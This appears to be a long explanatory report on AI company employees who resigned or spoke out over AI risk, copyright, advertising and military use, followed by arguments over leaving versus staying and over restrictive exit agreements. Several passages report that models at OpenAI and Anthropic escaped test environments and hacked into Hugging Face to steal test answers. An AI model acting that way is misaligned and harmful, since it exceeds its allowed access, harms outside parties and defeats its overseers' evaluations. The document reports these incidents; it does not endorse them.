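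The heads of AI companies often agree with their critics about the danger, whereas Facebook's executives disputed it. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recounts that in 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote, "Humanity needs to wake up." So a researcher who resigns and says AI could kill everyone is repeating something the public could have heard from the chief executive. Insiders add more when they describe what the company is doing about the danger, such as how much computing power its safety researchers get or whether a product skipped a review.

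News reports often run the departures together, but people left over quite different worries.

| Worry | Insiders | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or loss of control | Hinton, Kokotajlo, Coxon | Very little in advance |
| Safety culture | Leike, Saunders, Robinson | Budgets, test results and security records |
| Copyright | Balaji | Court rulings |
| Advertising | Hitzig | How the company's advertising changes over time |
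| Military use | Kalinowski | The terms of the contract and how the military uses the models |

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020. His sister Daniela, who ran safety and policy, also left, along with the policy director, Jack Clark, and Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of the language model GPT-3. They founded Anthropic with several other colleagues in 2021.

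Anthropic's founders published no warning when they left OpenAI. ABC15 reports that they cited concerns about governance. OpenAI wished the group well, and Altman said he looked forward to collaborating with them. In 2024, Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

In Hirschman's terms, this was exit with very little voice. Worried researchers at OpenAI could later move to a rival that said it put safety first, but the new company also added another competitor to the race that worried them.

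### Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023, aged 75, after ten years there. In the 1980s he had helped popularise backpropagation, the method that trains neural networks by adjusting their connections to reduce their errors. He told *The New York Times* that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He has put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to Lichtenberg.

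Geoffrey Hinton based his warning on how machines learn. A human brain has around 100 trillion connections, and he thought the largest language models had at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 held far more factual knowledge than any one person. He thought this suggested that backpropagation might be a better way of learning than the brain's method. Thousands of copies of the same model can also learn different things and share them immediately, which people cannot do. His reasoning used no secrets from Google, so any computer scientist could assess it.

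Hinton wrote that Google had acted very responsibly, and that he had left so he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied that the company remained committed to a responsible approach to AI.

### Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, both left OpenAI in the same week of May 2024. The Next Web reports that OpenAI then dissolved the team.

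Leike gave his reasons in a series of posts on X. He wrote that his disagreements with the leadership over its priorities had reached a breaking point, and said that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his remark about "shiny products" from the posts. The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024) adds that he called for cultural change.

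Leike published no documents, but his claim about computing power was specific enough for reporters to follow up. Within days, people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and had never delivered the promised 20%. Altman answered that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, made no accusations against the company when he resigned. He posted that he was confident it would build "both safe and beneficial" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less anything a person can. He wanted to work on something personally meaningful, which turned out to be his own company, Safe Superintelligence.

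Sutskever did not write that he was leaving over safety, though Lichtenberg describes his exit as coming amid disputes about it and may be right. Six months earlier, Sutskever and three other board members had removed Altman as chief executive, but Sutskever changed his mind when most of the staff threatened to leave. In a 2025 deposition, he confirmed that before the vote he had sent the board's independent members a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. That complaint was about a colleague's honesty, and he made it privately rather than to the public.

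### Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and "A Right to Warn"

Daniel Kokotajlo left his job researching AI governance at OpenAI in April 2024, saying he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He told *The New York Times* that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to reach AGI first. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that he made only one specific complaint, that Microsoft was believed to have put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing. Microsoft first denied this, but later told the *Times* that it had run a small early test without prior review by the safety board it shared with OpenAI, which at least partly confirmed his complaint.

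Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) in August that he estimated about half of the 30 or so people working on the long-term risks of AGI at OpenAI had left. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about those risks, and said that the communications and lobbying departments had a growing influence over what they could publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

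William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI, some of them on the Superalignment team, and resigned in February 2024. In an interview he compared the company to the builders of the *Titanic*, and said he would rather have worked for something like the Apollo programme. In September he told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have got around OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. An auditor with the security records could check this claim.

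Both men signed the "right to warn" letter of June 2024. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, were current or former Google DeepMind employees. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Hinton endorsed the letter, as did Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks. In October 2026, Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies.

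The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish such criticism by taking away vested equity, meaning shares an employee has already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns about risks with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
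3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can take these concerns to the same bodies or to the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth commitment goes furthest because it would sometimes protect people who reveal company secrets. The signatories accepted that once a good anonymous process existed, staff should use it first.

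OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It also pointed to its anonymous hotline for employees, which meets only part of the second request because it gives them no route to a regulator.

Platformer found the allegations thin. It complained that people who sign such letters rarely connect their fears to particular products or decisions, and say little about what safe development would look like. It also acknowledged that this might be because their contracts forbade them to say more. OpenAI had begun to soften its exit agreements a few weeks earlier, after Vox reported on them.

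The criticism is fair when applied to the extinction warning, for which the letter offered almost no evidence. It matters less for the four requests, because readers needed only the contract terms to judge whether employees could speak freely, and OpenAI had admitted that some of those terms were wrong.

### Copyright, readiness and mental health

Suchir Balaji worked at OpenAI for almost four years and helped gather the internet text it used to train GPT-4. He left in August 2024, and that October he told *The New York Times* that the company had broken copyright law. His complaint was unrelated to losing control of AI. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported it alongside another researcher's resignation.

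US law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and courts weigh four factors, including whether the copying harms the market for the original. In an essay on his own website, Balaji argued that chatbots compete with the sources they learn from. His main example was Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and he cited research finding that its traffic fell by about 12% after ChatGPT came out. Balaji, who was not a lawyer, knew first-hand what OpenAI had collected, but his argument relied on published studies and his reading of the law. OpenAI replied that it trained its models on publicly available data in a way that fair use and long-standing precedents protected.

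Balaji died in November 2024, aged 26. San Francisco's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, which his parents dispute.

In the same article, Meyer reported the resignation of Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing itself and the world for AGI. Brundage wrote that no frontier company, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and neither was the world. He did not expect OpenAI's leaders to find this controversial. He left mainly to publish freely and be more independent. OpenAI said it supported his decision, and it disbanded his team.

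Steven Adler ran tests of dangerous capabilities at OpenAI and left in late 2024 after four years. In January 2025 he wrote that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development and that no company had solved alignment. Nine months later, in *The New York Times*, he called on OpenAI to publish regular data to prove its claim that it had reduced ChatGPT's mental health risks. The company had given this as its reason for planning to let adults have erotic conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI had just released some figures, including an estimate that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with clear signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Adler objected that a single set of figures could not show whether the problem was getting better or worse.

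### Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig

Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig announced their departures in the same week of February 2026. Reporters often wrote about them together, though the departures had little in common apart from the timing.

Sharma led a team at Anthropic that researched safeguards, including defences against the use of AI to help make biological weapons. His resignation letter, which he posted on X, drew attention because he wrote that the world was in peril. In the next sentence, he wrote that the peril came "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from many connected crises. Gizmodo found the threat vague and followed his explanatory footnote to a book on "CosmoErotic Humanism", a philosophy that few AI researchers had heard of.

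Sharma planned to study poetry after resigning. He came closest to criticising Anthropic when he wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it is to let values govern actions. He gave no example, so outsiders can't tell whether he meant a particular decision. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his research, and that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its safeguards more broadly.

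Hitzig is an economist who spent two years at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models. She resigned on the day it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in *The New York Times*. She wrote that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts because they believed it had no ulterior motive, and that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself.

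She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's stated principles, but predicted that the revenue would give the company strong reasons to abandon them later. She cited Facebook, which in its early years promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, and later dropped the votes. She suggested alternatives, such as charging businesses more to subsidise free access, or giving an independent body binding power over how the company uses conversations.

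OpenAI said that it labels advertisements and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers, that they do not influence those answers, and that advertisers cannot see users' conversations. Hitzig had mostly conceded this about OpenAI's current practice, but her claim is about what the company will do under commercial pressure, which can be judged only by its later conduct. In 2024, Altman had called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described advertisements as a last resort.

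Two of xAI's co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, announced in the same week that they were leaving. Tech Brew (2026) included them in a story about departures and ethics, although both posted friendly farewells and Elon Musk implied that he had pushed them out. Neither gave any sign of leaving over safety, so counting all exits overstates how many people left in protest.

Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, did resign in protest the following month. She said she was leaving on "principle" because of how the company had handled its Pentagon agreement, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Her objection was closer to those of Google's employees than to Hinton's.

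### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. About a week later, Anthropic reported break-ins by its own models. Until these reports of break-ins at real companies, warnings about AI systems acting against their developers' wishes had relied mainly on laboratory experiments.

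On 28 July, employees of several frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing the whole field.

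Signatures grew from 1,171 in one early version to 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). Unlike most of the OpenAI employees who signed in 2024, the leading signatories in July 2026 gave their names and held some of the most senior jobs in the industry. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. Leike signed as an employee of Anthropic, and Sutskever signed from Safe Superintelligence.

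The letter did not ask any company to slow down, perhaps because it had to be mild enough for both chief executives and junior researchers to sign. Peter Wildeford, who leads policy at the AI Policy Network and had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause", according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories did want the option to pause. Altman, who was not among the leading names, said the next day that he too had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

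Some personal comments under the statement went much further. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the situation "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. His point is awkward for the chief executives who signed, because they could have started that work without the government.

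### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Coxon was 27 and worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He resigned in September 2026 in protest at employers who had acknowledged the danger of their work and continued anyway.

He wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. He also said private companies should not be deciding by themselves whether to build such systems. He told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI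 and China, which helped people at Anthropic justify pressing on.

Coxon relied on what he had seen and heard at work and offered no documents. He knew OpenAI much better than Anthropic, where he had spent only four months. He left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested. Neither company immediately responded, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), although Anthropic had recently said it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

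Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune. MPR News reported that it reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views in 2024, and Sharma's drew about one million in its first 48 hours.

Lichtenberg doubts that the argument explains the difference, because more senior people had already made it. He thinks the timing helped, because Americans had turned against data centres during 2026 and were more willing to hear bad news about AI. He also points to the "availability cascade", a term from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein for the way a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread true and false claims equally easily, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence either way of whether he was right.

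The Anthropic worker who quit offered the public very little advice, and Fortune's AI reporter complained that posts like his leave people "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". He did urge other researchers to reconsider their work and to use "this moment to call for different conditions", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). The day before, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also warned that the world was unprepared for rapid progress in AI.

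Several of Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed with him while keeping their jobs, whereas earlier resignations had usually been followed by a company statement or silence. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction received the most attention, but he also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". He added that he believed the company was trying its best.

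Hubinger's admission about the plan is more useful than his probability estimate. The estimate is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, as The Next Web notes, and other researchers put the figure far lower. But Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science, so he would know if the company had a plan, and he had little reason to invent an admission that embarrassed his employer. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found responses like Hubinger's more shocking than the resignation.

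Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Outsiders can't measure that, though the names on the July letter are consistent with it. He said that current techniques could "nudge AIs towards better behavior" but couldn't be counted on to align a model, and he cited that summer's hacking incidents as evidence. Nolan reported that Marks said companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

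Hubinger and Marks agreed with Coxon, which makes it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee. The three had the same information and similar fears but disagreed about what to do. Coxon thought the race made the work indefensible, while Hubinger and Marks stayed to work on the problem.

### David Robinson

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. During his three and a half years there, he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He announced his resignation in an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026.

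He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", releasing products and fixing problems as they appeared. He argued that this stops being safe once AI agents can act by themselves, because one mistake might do great damage before anyone notices. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports his view that his former colleagues are smart and try to make good choices, but that OpenAI is failing to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next".

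Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants and busy airports, which use slow planning and several layers of backup so that a single human error cannot cause a disaster. He thought new laws would not be enough without this change in culture, and that AI companies would need help from people who already knew how to run such places. He also called for a new science of keeping dangerous agents under control. The comparison is limited because engineers understand how reactors fail much better than anyone understands how language models fail.

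His main evidence was a publicly known incident in which OpenAI failed to stop its own models from hacking into Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its tests. This supports his claim about weak safeguards, although a single incident can't establish the culture of a whole company. AIWI's summary of anonymous disclosures also supports this claim. It describes disbanded safety teams at OpenAI and safety evaluations of flagship models that shrank from months to days, but AIWI relied on published accounts and did not ask the companies about them.

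OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Days before the essay appeared, it had cancelled the launch of a new model that failed the company's safety tests. The cancellation is evidence in OpenAI's favour, because cancelling a launch costs money and the tests had worked as intended. It doesn't fully answer Robinson, though, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing at the time, and one was never meant for release. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three other safety researchers, who dispute its reasons.

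Robinson's complaint is easier to investigate than a forecast of extinction, because an inspector could read OpenAI's test records and find out how long its staff had to review each launch. An inspector could not check the forecast by Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI researcher who later became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. He wrote in *Time* that he put the chance of extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%.

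## Whether worried employees should leave or stay

Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger both think AI could kill everyone, yet Coxon left Anthropic and Hubinger still works there. Many people who publicly debate this choice share their fear but disagree about how much one employee can change from inside and how much the company gains by keeping that employee.

### Bengio's appeal

Yoshua Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) is an open letter to the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. He starts by admitting that for years he played down colleagues' warnings, telling himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find a fix in time. He calls this motivated reasoning, because he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He changed his mind after ChatGPT came out.

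Bengio argues that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the arguments that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China, or that one company must reach it before its less moral rivals, because he thinks no country or company is ready to build such AI safely. He also doubts that governments will regulate in time. He compares the situation to the American offer in 1946 to put the atomic bomb under international control, which failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first.

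Bengio wants worried staff to work at places like LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that respects human safety instructions. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He is therefore recruiting for his own organisation, although he is open about it. He says he does not judge those who stay, and grants that they have far more information and resources than the public.

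In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues more bluntly that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have "a damn good reason" to continue. He was answering another blogger, Scott Alexander, who supports campaigning for a global pause but objects to relying mainly on people stopping unilaterally and raising awareness.

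### The case for staying

Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that if a worried person turns down a job at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, the company will not slow down at all, because plenty of talented engineers want to work there and someone equally skilled who does not care about extinction will take the job. Halberstadt adds that a worried employee can at least choose research that might still work on much more capable systems. He also thinks that insiders have more influence than outsiders, and that resigning over a specific decision makes a bigger impression than never having joined.

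Some researchers who have stayed add that their work can do good even if the company as a whole does harm. They can look for dangerous behaviour in models that outsiders cannot examine, and argue for caution while managers are still deciding. A few say they would quit if enough people at rival companies did the same, but they don't expect that. The July 2026 letter is some evidence that their rivals' employees are more worried than they had assumed, though signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job.

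### Replacement and influence

The claim that a less careful person will fill the vacancy is more convincing for some jobs than for others. Experienced AI researchers have reportedly received pay packages as high as $10 million (Fortune, 2024). Companies would be unlikely to offer that much if equally good candidates were easy to find. Sometimes nobody fills the vacancy, as when OpenAI disbanded the teams that Jan Leike and Miles Brundage had led. A leader who expects their team to be disbanded if they leave has a better reason to stay than one who only fears a careless successor.

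Halberstadt's points about replacement and influence are also in tension. An employee who is easy to replace lacks the bargaining power that Google's staff had in 2018. Such an employee can still persuade managers with good evidence, but a threat to resign won't worry them much.

Insiders have had mixed success influencing what companies release. OpenAI cancelled a launch in September 2026 because the model failed safety tests that somebody inside the company had to design and run. But Leike's requests for computing power and Alex Turner's lobbying against Google's Pentagon contract failed.

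Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and quit around August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes growing disturbed by how hard it seemed to justify any decision that might put Anthropic behind its rivals. One example was that the company dropped a commitment to pause its progress under certain conditions. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, such as bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next big training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. Employees may have won these changes by arguing for them. But Anthropic announced the evaluators and the delay after Coxon's resignation made AI risk front-page news, so outside pressure may deserve much of the credit.

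Some who stay avoid public criticism because they fear senior managers would come to see safety researchers as troublemakers. They prefer to argue internally. That may well work better, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

### What safety work does for the company

Much of this work is "prosaic alignment", which means making today's kinds of models behave better with today's kinds of methods. Its critics, as Halberstadt describes them, say that companies have to align a model before releasing it, so this research helps them move faster. They doubt the methods will work on superintelligence. They also think the research reduces the chance of a small, frightening accident that might persuade humanity to pause. Its defenders reply that what researchers are learning might help with superintelligence. At the least, they say, the work could make it safe to use models a generation or two more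 advanced than would otherwise be possible, and those models could speed up alignment research.

Whether a worried employee should stay probably depends on their work. A test for dangerous capabilities can stop a launch, as it did at OpenAI, whereas training a model to follow instructions more reliably mostly makes it a better product. An employee could consider which of these kinds of work takes up most of their week.

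A company also benefits from its safety researchers' reputation. When Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, Fortune suggested that a demonstrated commitment to safety might become more important in competing for staff. If so, a respected safety team helps its employer hire the people who make models more powerful. Hubinger reduced this effect without resigning by saying publicly that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

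### Information and bias

Once people leave, they soon fall behind on what the companies are doing. Joe Benton, who publicly backed Coxon's account, had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he warns that a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". He describes former colleagues who feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they risk taking part in enormous harm if they continue. He chose to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems, where he hopes to show that outside checks are possible.

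But employees cannot always share what they know. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that from about 2022, DeepMind and OpenAI tightened their control over what staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee remembered an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. The person said this also affected which projects people were willing to take on. The public may therefore not benefit from what a researcher learns by staying.

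Leaving can also help insiders correct mistaken beliefs. After quitting, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations, many with people at other AI companies, and became less suspicious of Anthropic's competitors.

Money is the most obvious source of bias. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company that is losing allies who helped make it. Its employees own shares that could lose much of their value if they persuaded it to stop. Some have pledged a large part of their shares to charity. This reduces their potential personal gain, but someone who wants to give away as much as possible still has a reason to want the share price to rise.

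Several employees say that their colleagues' opinions sway them more than their company shares do. Zarkesh's letter supports this. Zarkesh writes that people who see themselves as altruists find it extraordinarily uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful, and that biases are hard to notice when the clever, well-meaning people around you share them. Bengio describes his own motivated reasoning in terms of love of the work and doesn't mention money.

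Bias also affects people outside the companies. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, argues that funding and career incentives pull the whole AI safety community towards working with frontier AI companies and away from criticising them. Douglas has heard of people applying for safety fellowships mainly because they expect them to lead quickly to jobs at these companies. People who have already resigned have a different bias, since they want to believe the sacrifice was worth it.

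### Whether leaving makes people listen

Mowshowitz says that quitting while raising the alarm "obviously works", and Coxon is his best example. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post, but adds that chief executives' calls for a slowdown increased it further.

*One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. By September 2026, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and solved a famous mathematical problem, and many more people were ready to worry. If Lambert is right, the next researcher to resign can't count on a similar audience. Coxon also benefited because Hubinger and Marks had stayed and could back him with up-to-date knowledge.

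Hirschman's railway example shows how an organisation can suffer when the people who care most leave first. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI had lost about half of its long-term risk researchers by August 2024. Any of the researchers who left might have objected to a later launch, and their remaining colleagues had fewer allies.

But Hirschman also thought that managers listen more closely to someone who might leave. Zarkesh writes that few people leave Anthropic, so its managers may have had little reason to take the possibility seriously. Halberstadt advises employees to set red lines publicly before they join. This could keep critics inside while making their threat to leave believable, especially if several colleagues commit to the same line. The line has to be something they can clearly observe, such as the company releasing a model that failed a particular test, because a vague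 one like "if the company becomes reckless" would leave too much room for excuses.

### An illustrative calculation

In a hypothetical example, a planned release has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and one fix would cut that to 1%. An employee can stay and argue for the fix, or resign and warn the public, leaving a successor who may argue for it. For simplicity, assume that the successor and the public warning never both succeed, so their chances of success can be added.

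| | Careless successor, influential staff | Equally careful successor, weak staff |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the employee wins the fix by staying | 30% | 5% |
| Chance the successor wins it | 5% | 5% |
| Chance the public warning forces it | 10% | 10% |
| Risk of disaster if the employee stays | 1.70% | 1.95% |
| Risk of disaster if the employee leaves | 1.85% | 1.85% |

The employee should stay under the first set of assumptions and leave under the second. In general, staying is better here only if the employee's chance of getting the problem fixed is greater than the successor's chance plus the chance that the warning gets it fixed. Two people who agree about the danger can reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how much influence the employee or the successor would have inside the company.

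Some people would refuse to decide this way. Mowshowitz calls building something that might kill everyone "deontologically evil", meaning wrong whatever the consequences. On that view, a pre-training researcher can't justify the work by saying that somebody worse would otherwise do it. The objection applies less to an employee who only tests models for danger, because that person is not obviously helping to build them.

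### Founding a safer rival

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a rival company. Zarkesh still thinks they sincerely believed the world would be better off if the people building powerful AI understood its risks. A rival can also put pressure on the company its founders left by giving worried employees somewhere else to go, as Anthropic did for Leike. However, Anthropic also makes leaving OpenAI easier for the employees most likely to complain, as lorries did for customers of Nigeria's railways.

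The main objection is that a new company adds another competitor to the race. Zarkesh accuses Anthropic of speeding up the race by advancing the most capable models and adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Google. Zarkesh also thinks Chinese companies gained by training their models on the outputs of Anthropic's. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Each step was easier to justify if its competitors were untrustworthy, and Zarkesh worries that this gave Anthropic a reason to keep thinking badly of them.

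Defenders of Anthropic reply that some of its competitors don't believe in the risks. If Anthropic dropped out, they say, those companies would welcome the better odds of winning and hire its staff. This is plausible, but it would justify almost any amount of racing as long as one reckless competitor remained. The argument also weakens when competitors show restraint. Zarkesh points out that OpenAI recently published figures on how well its models predict text. Companies normally guard these figures closely, and publishing them could help companies agree on a common pace. But Zarkesh acknowledges that OpenAI may have chosen a measure that suits it.

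Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still "insufficient to meet the moment". An employee could accept that judgement and still prefer Anthropic to OpenAI, but the judgement is a poor reason to found another company. LawZero is a partial exception because it has no shareholders, though it too will have to show that it can build capable AI without speeding up everyone else.

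### What evidence would decide it

The most useful evidence would be a record of every launch that safety staff had tried to delay or change, with what they asked for and what the company did. If managers often agreed even when it cost the company money, that would strongly favour staying. It would also help to know who replaced the researchers who resigned, and whether the replacements continued their projects and objected as often. Release schedules could show whether alignment work had brought launches forward. Researchers could also compare the specific predictions of people who left with those of people who stayed, and check whether people who owned more shares had been more optimistic than the evidence justified.

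Outside evaluators with access to a company's records could start collecting most of this now. They would probably find that whether to leave or stay depends on the company and on the job, with different answers for a safety tester and a pre-training researcher. The argument over founding a safer rival is harder to settle, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced since 2021 without Anthropic.

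## How companies restrain and answer insiders

Current and former employees who decide to speak out usually have to reread their contracts first. Technology companies ask new staff to sign confidentiality agreements, and some offer employees another contract when they leave.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company, even by citing public facts. The agreement lasted for life, and people who signed could not reveal that it existed. Companies often offer severance pay in return for such agreements, but OpenAI put at risk pay that its staff had already earned. Part of that pay came as units that gave staff a share of future profits, and OpenAI's documents allowed it to cancel the vested units of leavers who refused to sign. It could also exclude leavers from the occasional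 sales at which staff turned units into cash. Because OpenAI was a private company, units were worth very little to someone who could never sell them.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left OpenAI in April 2024. His units were worth nearly $2 million, which he said was about 85% of his family's wealth. Vox reported the terms in mid-May. The next day Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the clause should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that let the company cancel units. Altman may have signed them without reading closely, but somebody at OpenAI knew how the terms worked, because the company had given some departing employees only a week to decide and resisted when they asked for longer.

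Within days OpenAI told former employees it was releasing them from the agreements, except where the promise was mutual, and Kokotajlo kept his units. Altman's statement that the company had never cancelled anyone's equity may well be true, since a company never has to carry out the threat if nearly everyone signs.

In July 2024 anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about other terms in OpenAI's contracts. According to The Washington Post, they said that staff had to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and had to give up their right to government rewards for whistleblowing. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Later that month a group of senators wrote to Altman. In the letter, published by Senator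 Schatz's office, they noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies and whistleblower channels, and asked whether OpenAI had them too.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic included such clauses in some of its severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised concerns about safety.

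Both companies kept their confidentiality agreements. The signatories of the "right to warn" letter thought these agreements were broad enough to stop them from voicing concerns outside the companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

### Meta's arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams signed a severance agreement with Facebook in 2017 that included a non-disparagement clause and sent disputes to private arbitration. When her memoir came out in March 2025, Meta asked for an emergency hearing. The arbitrator found that she had probably broken the agreement. He ordered her to stop promoting the book and disparaging Meta until a full hearing could decide the case.

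Meta's spokesman said the ruling confirmed that the "false and defamatory" book should never have been published. The arbitrator had not ruled on whether the book was true, because a true statement can also break a non-disparagement clause. To win a defamation case in an American court, Meta would have had to argue publicly about what happened. Meta justified going to arbitration simply by saying that she had accepted the terms voluntarily as part of her departure.

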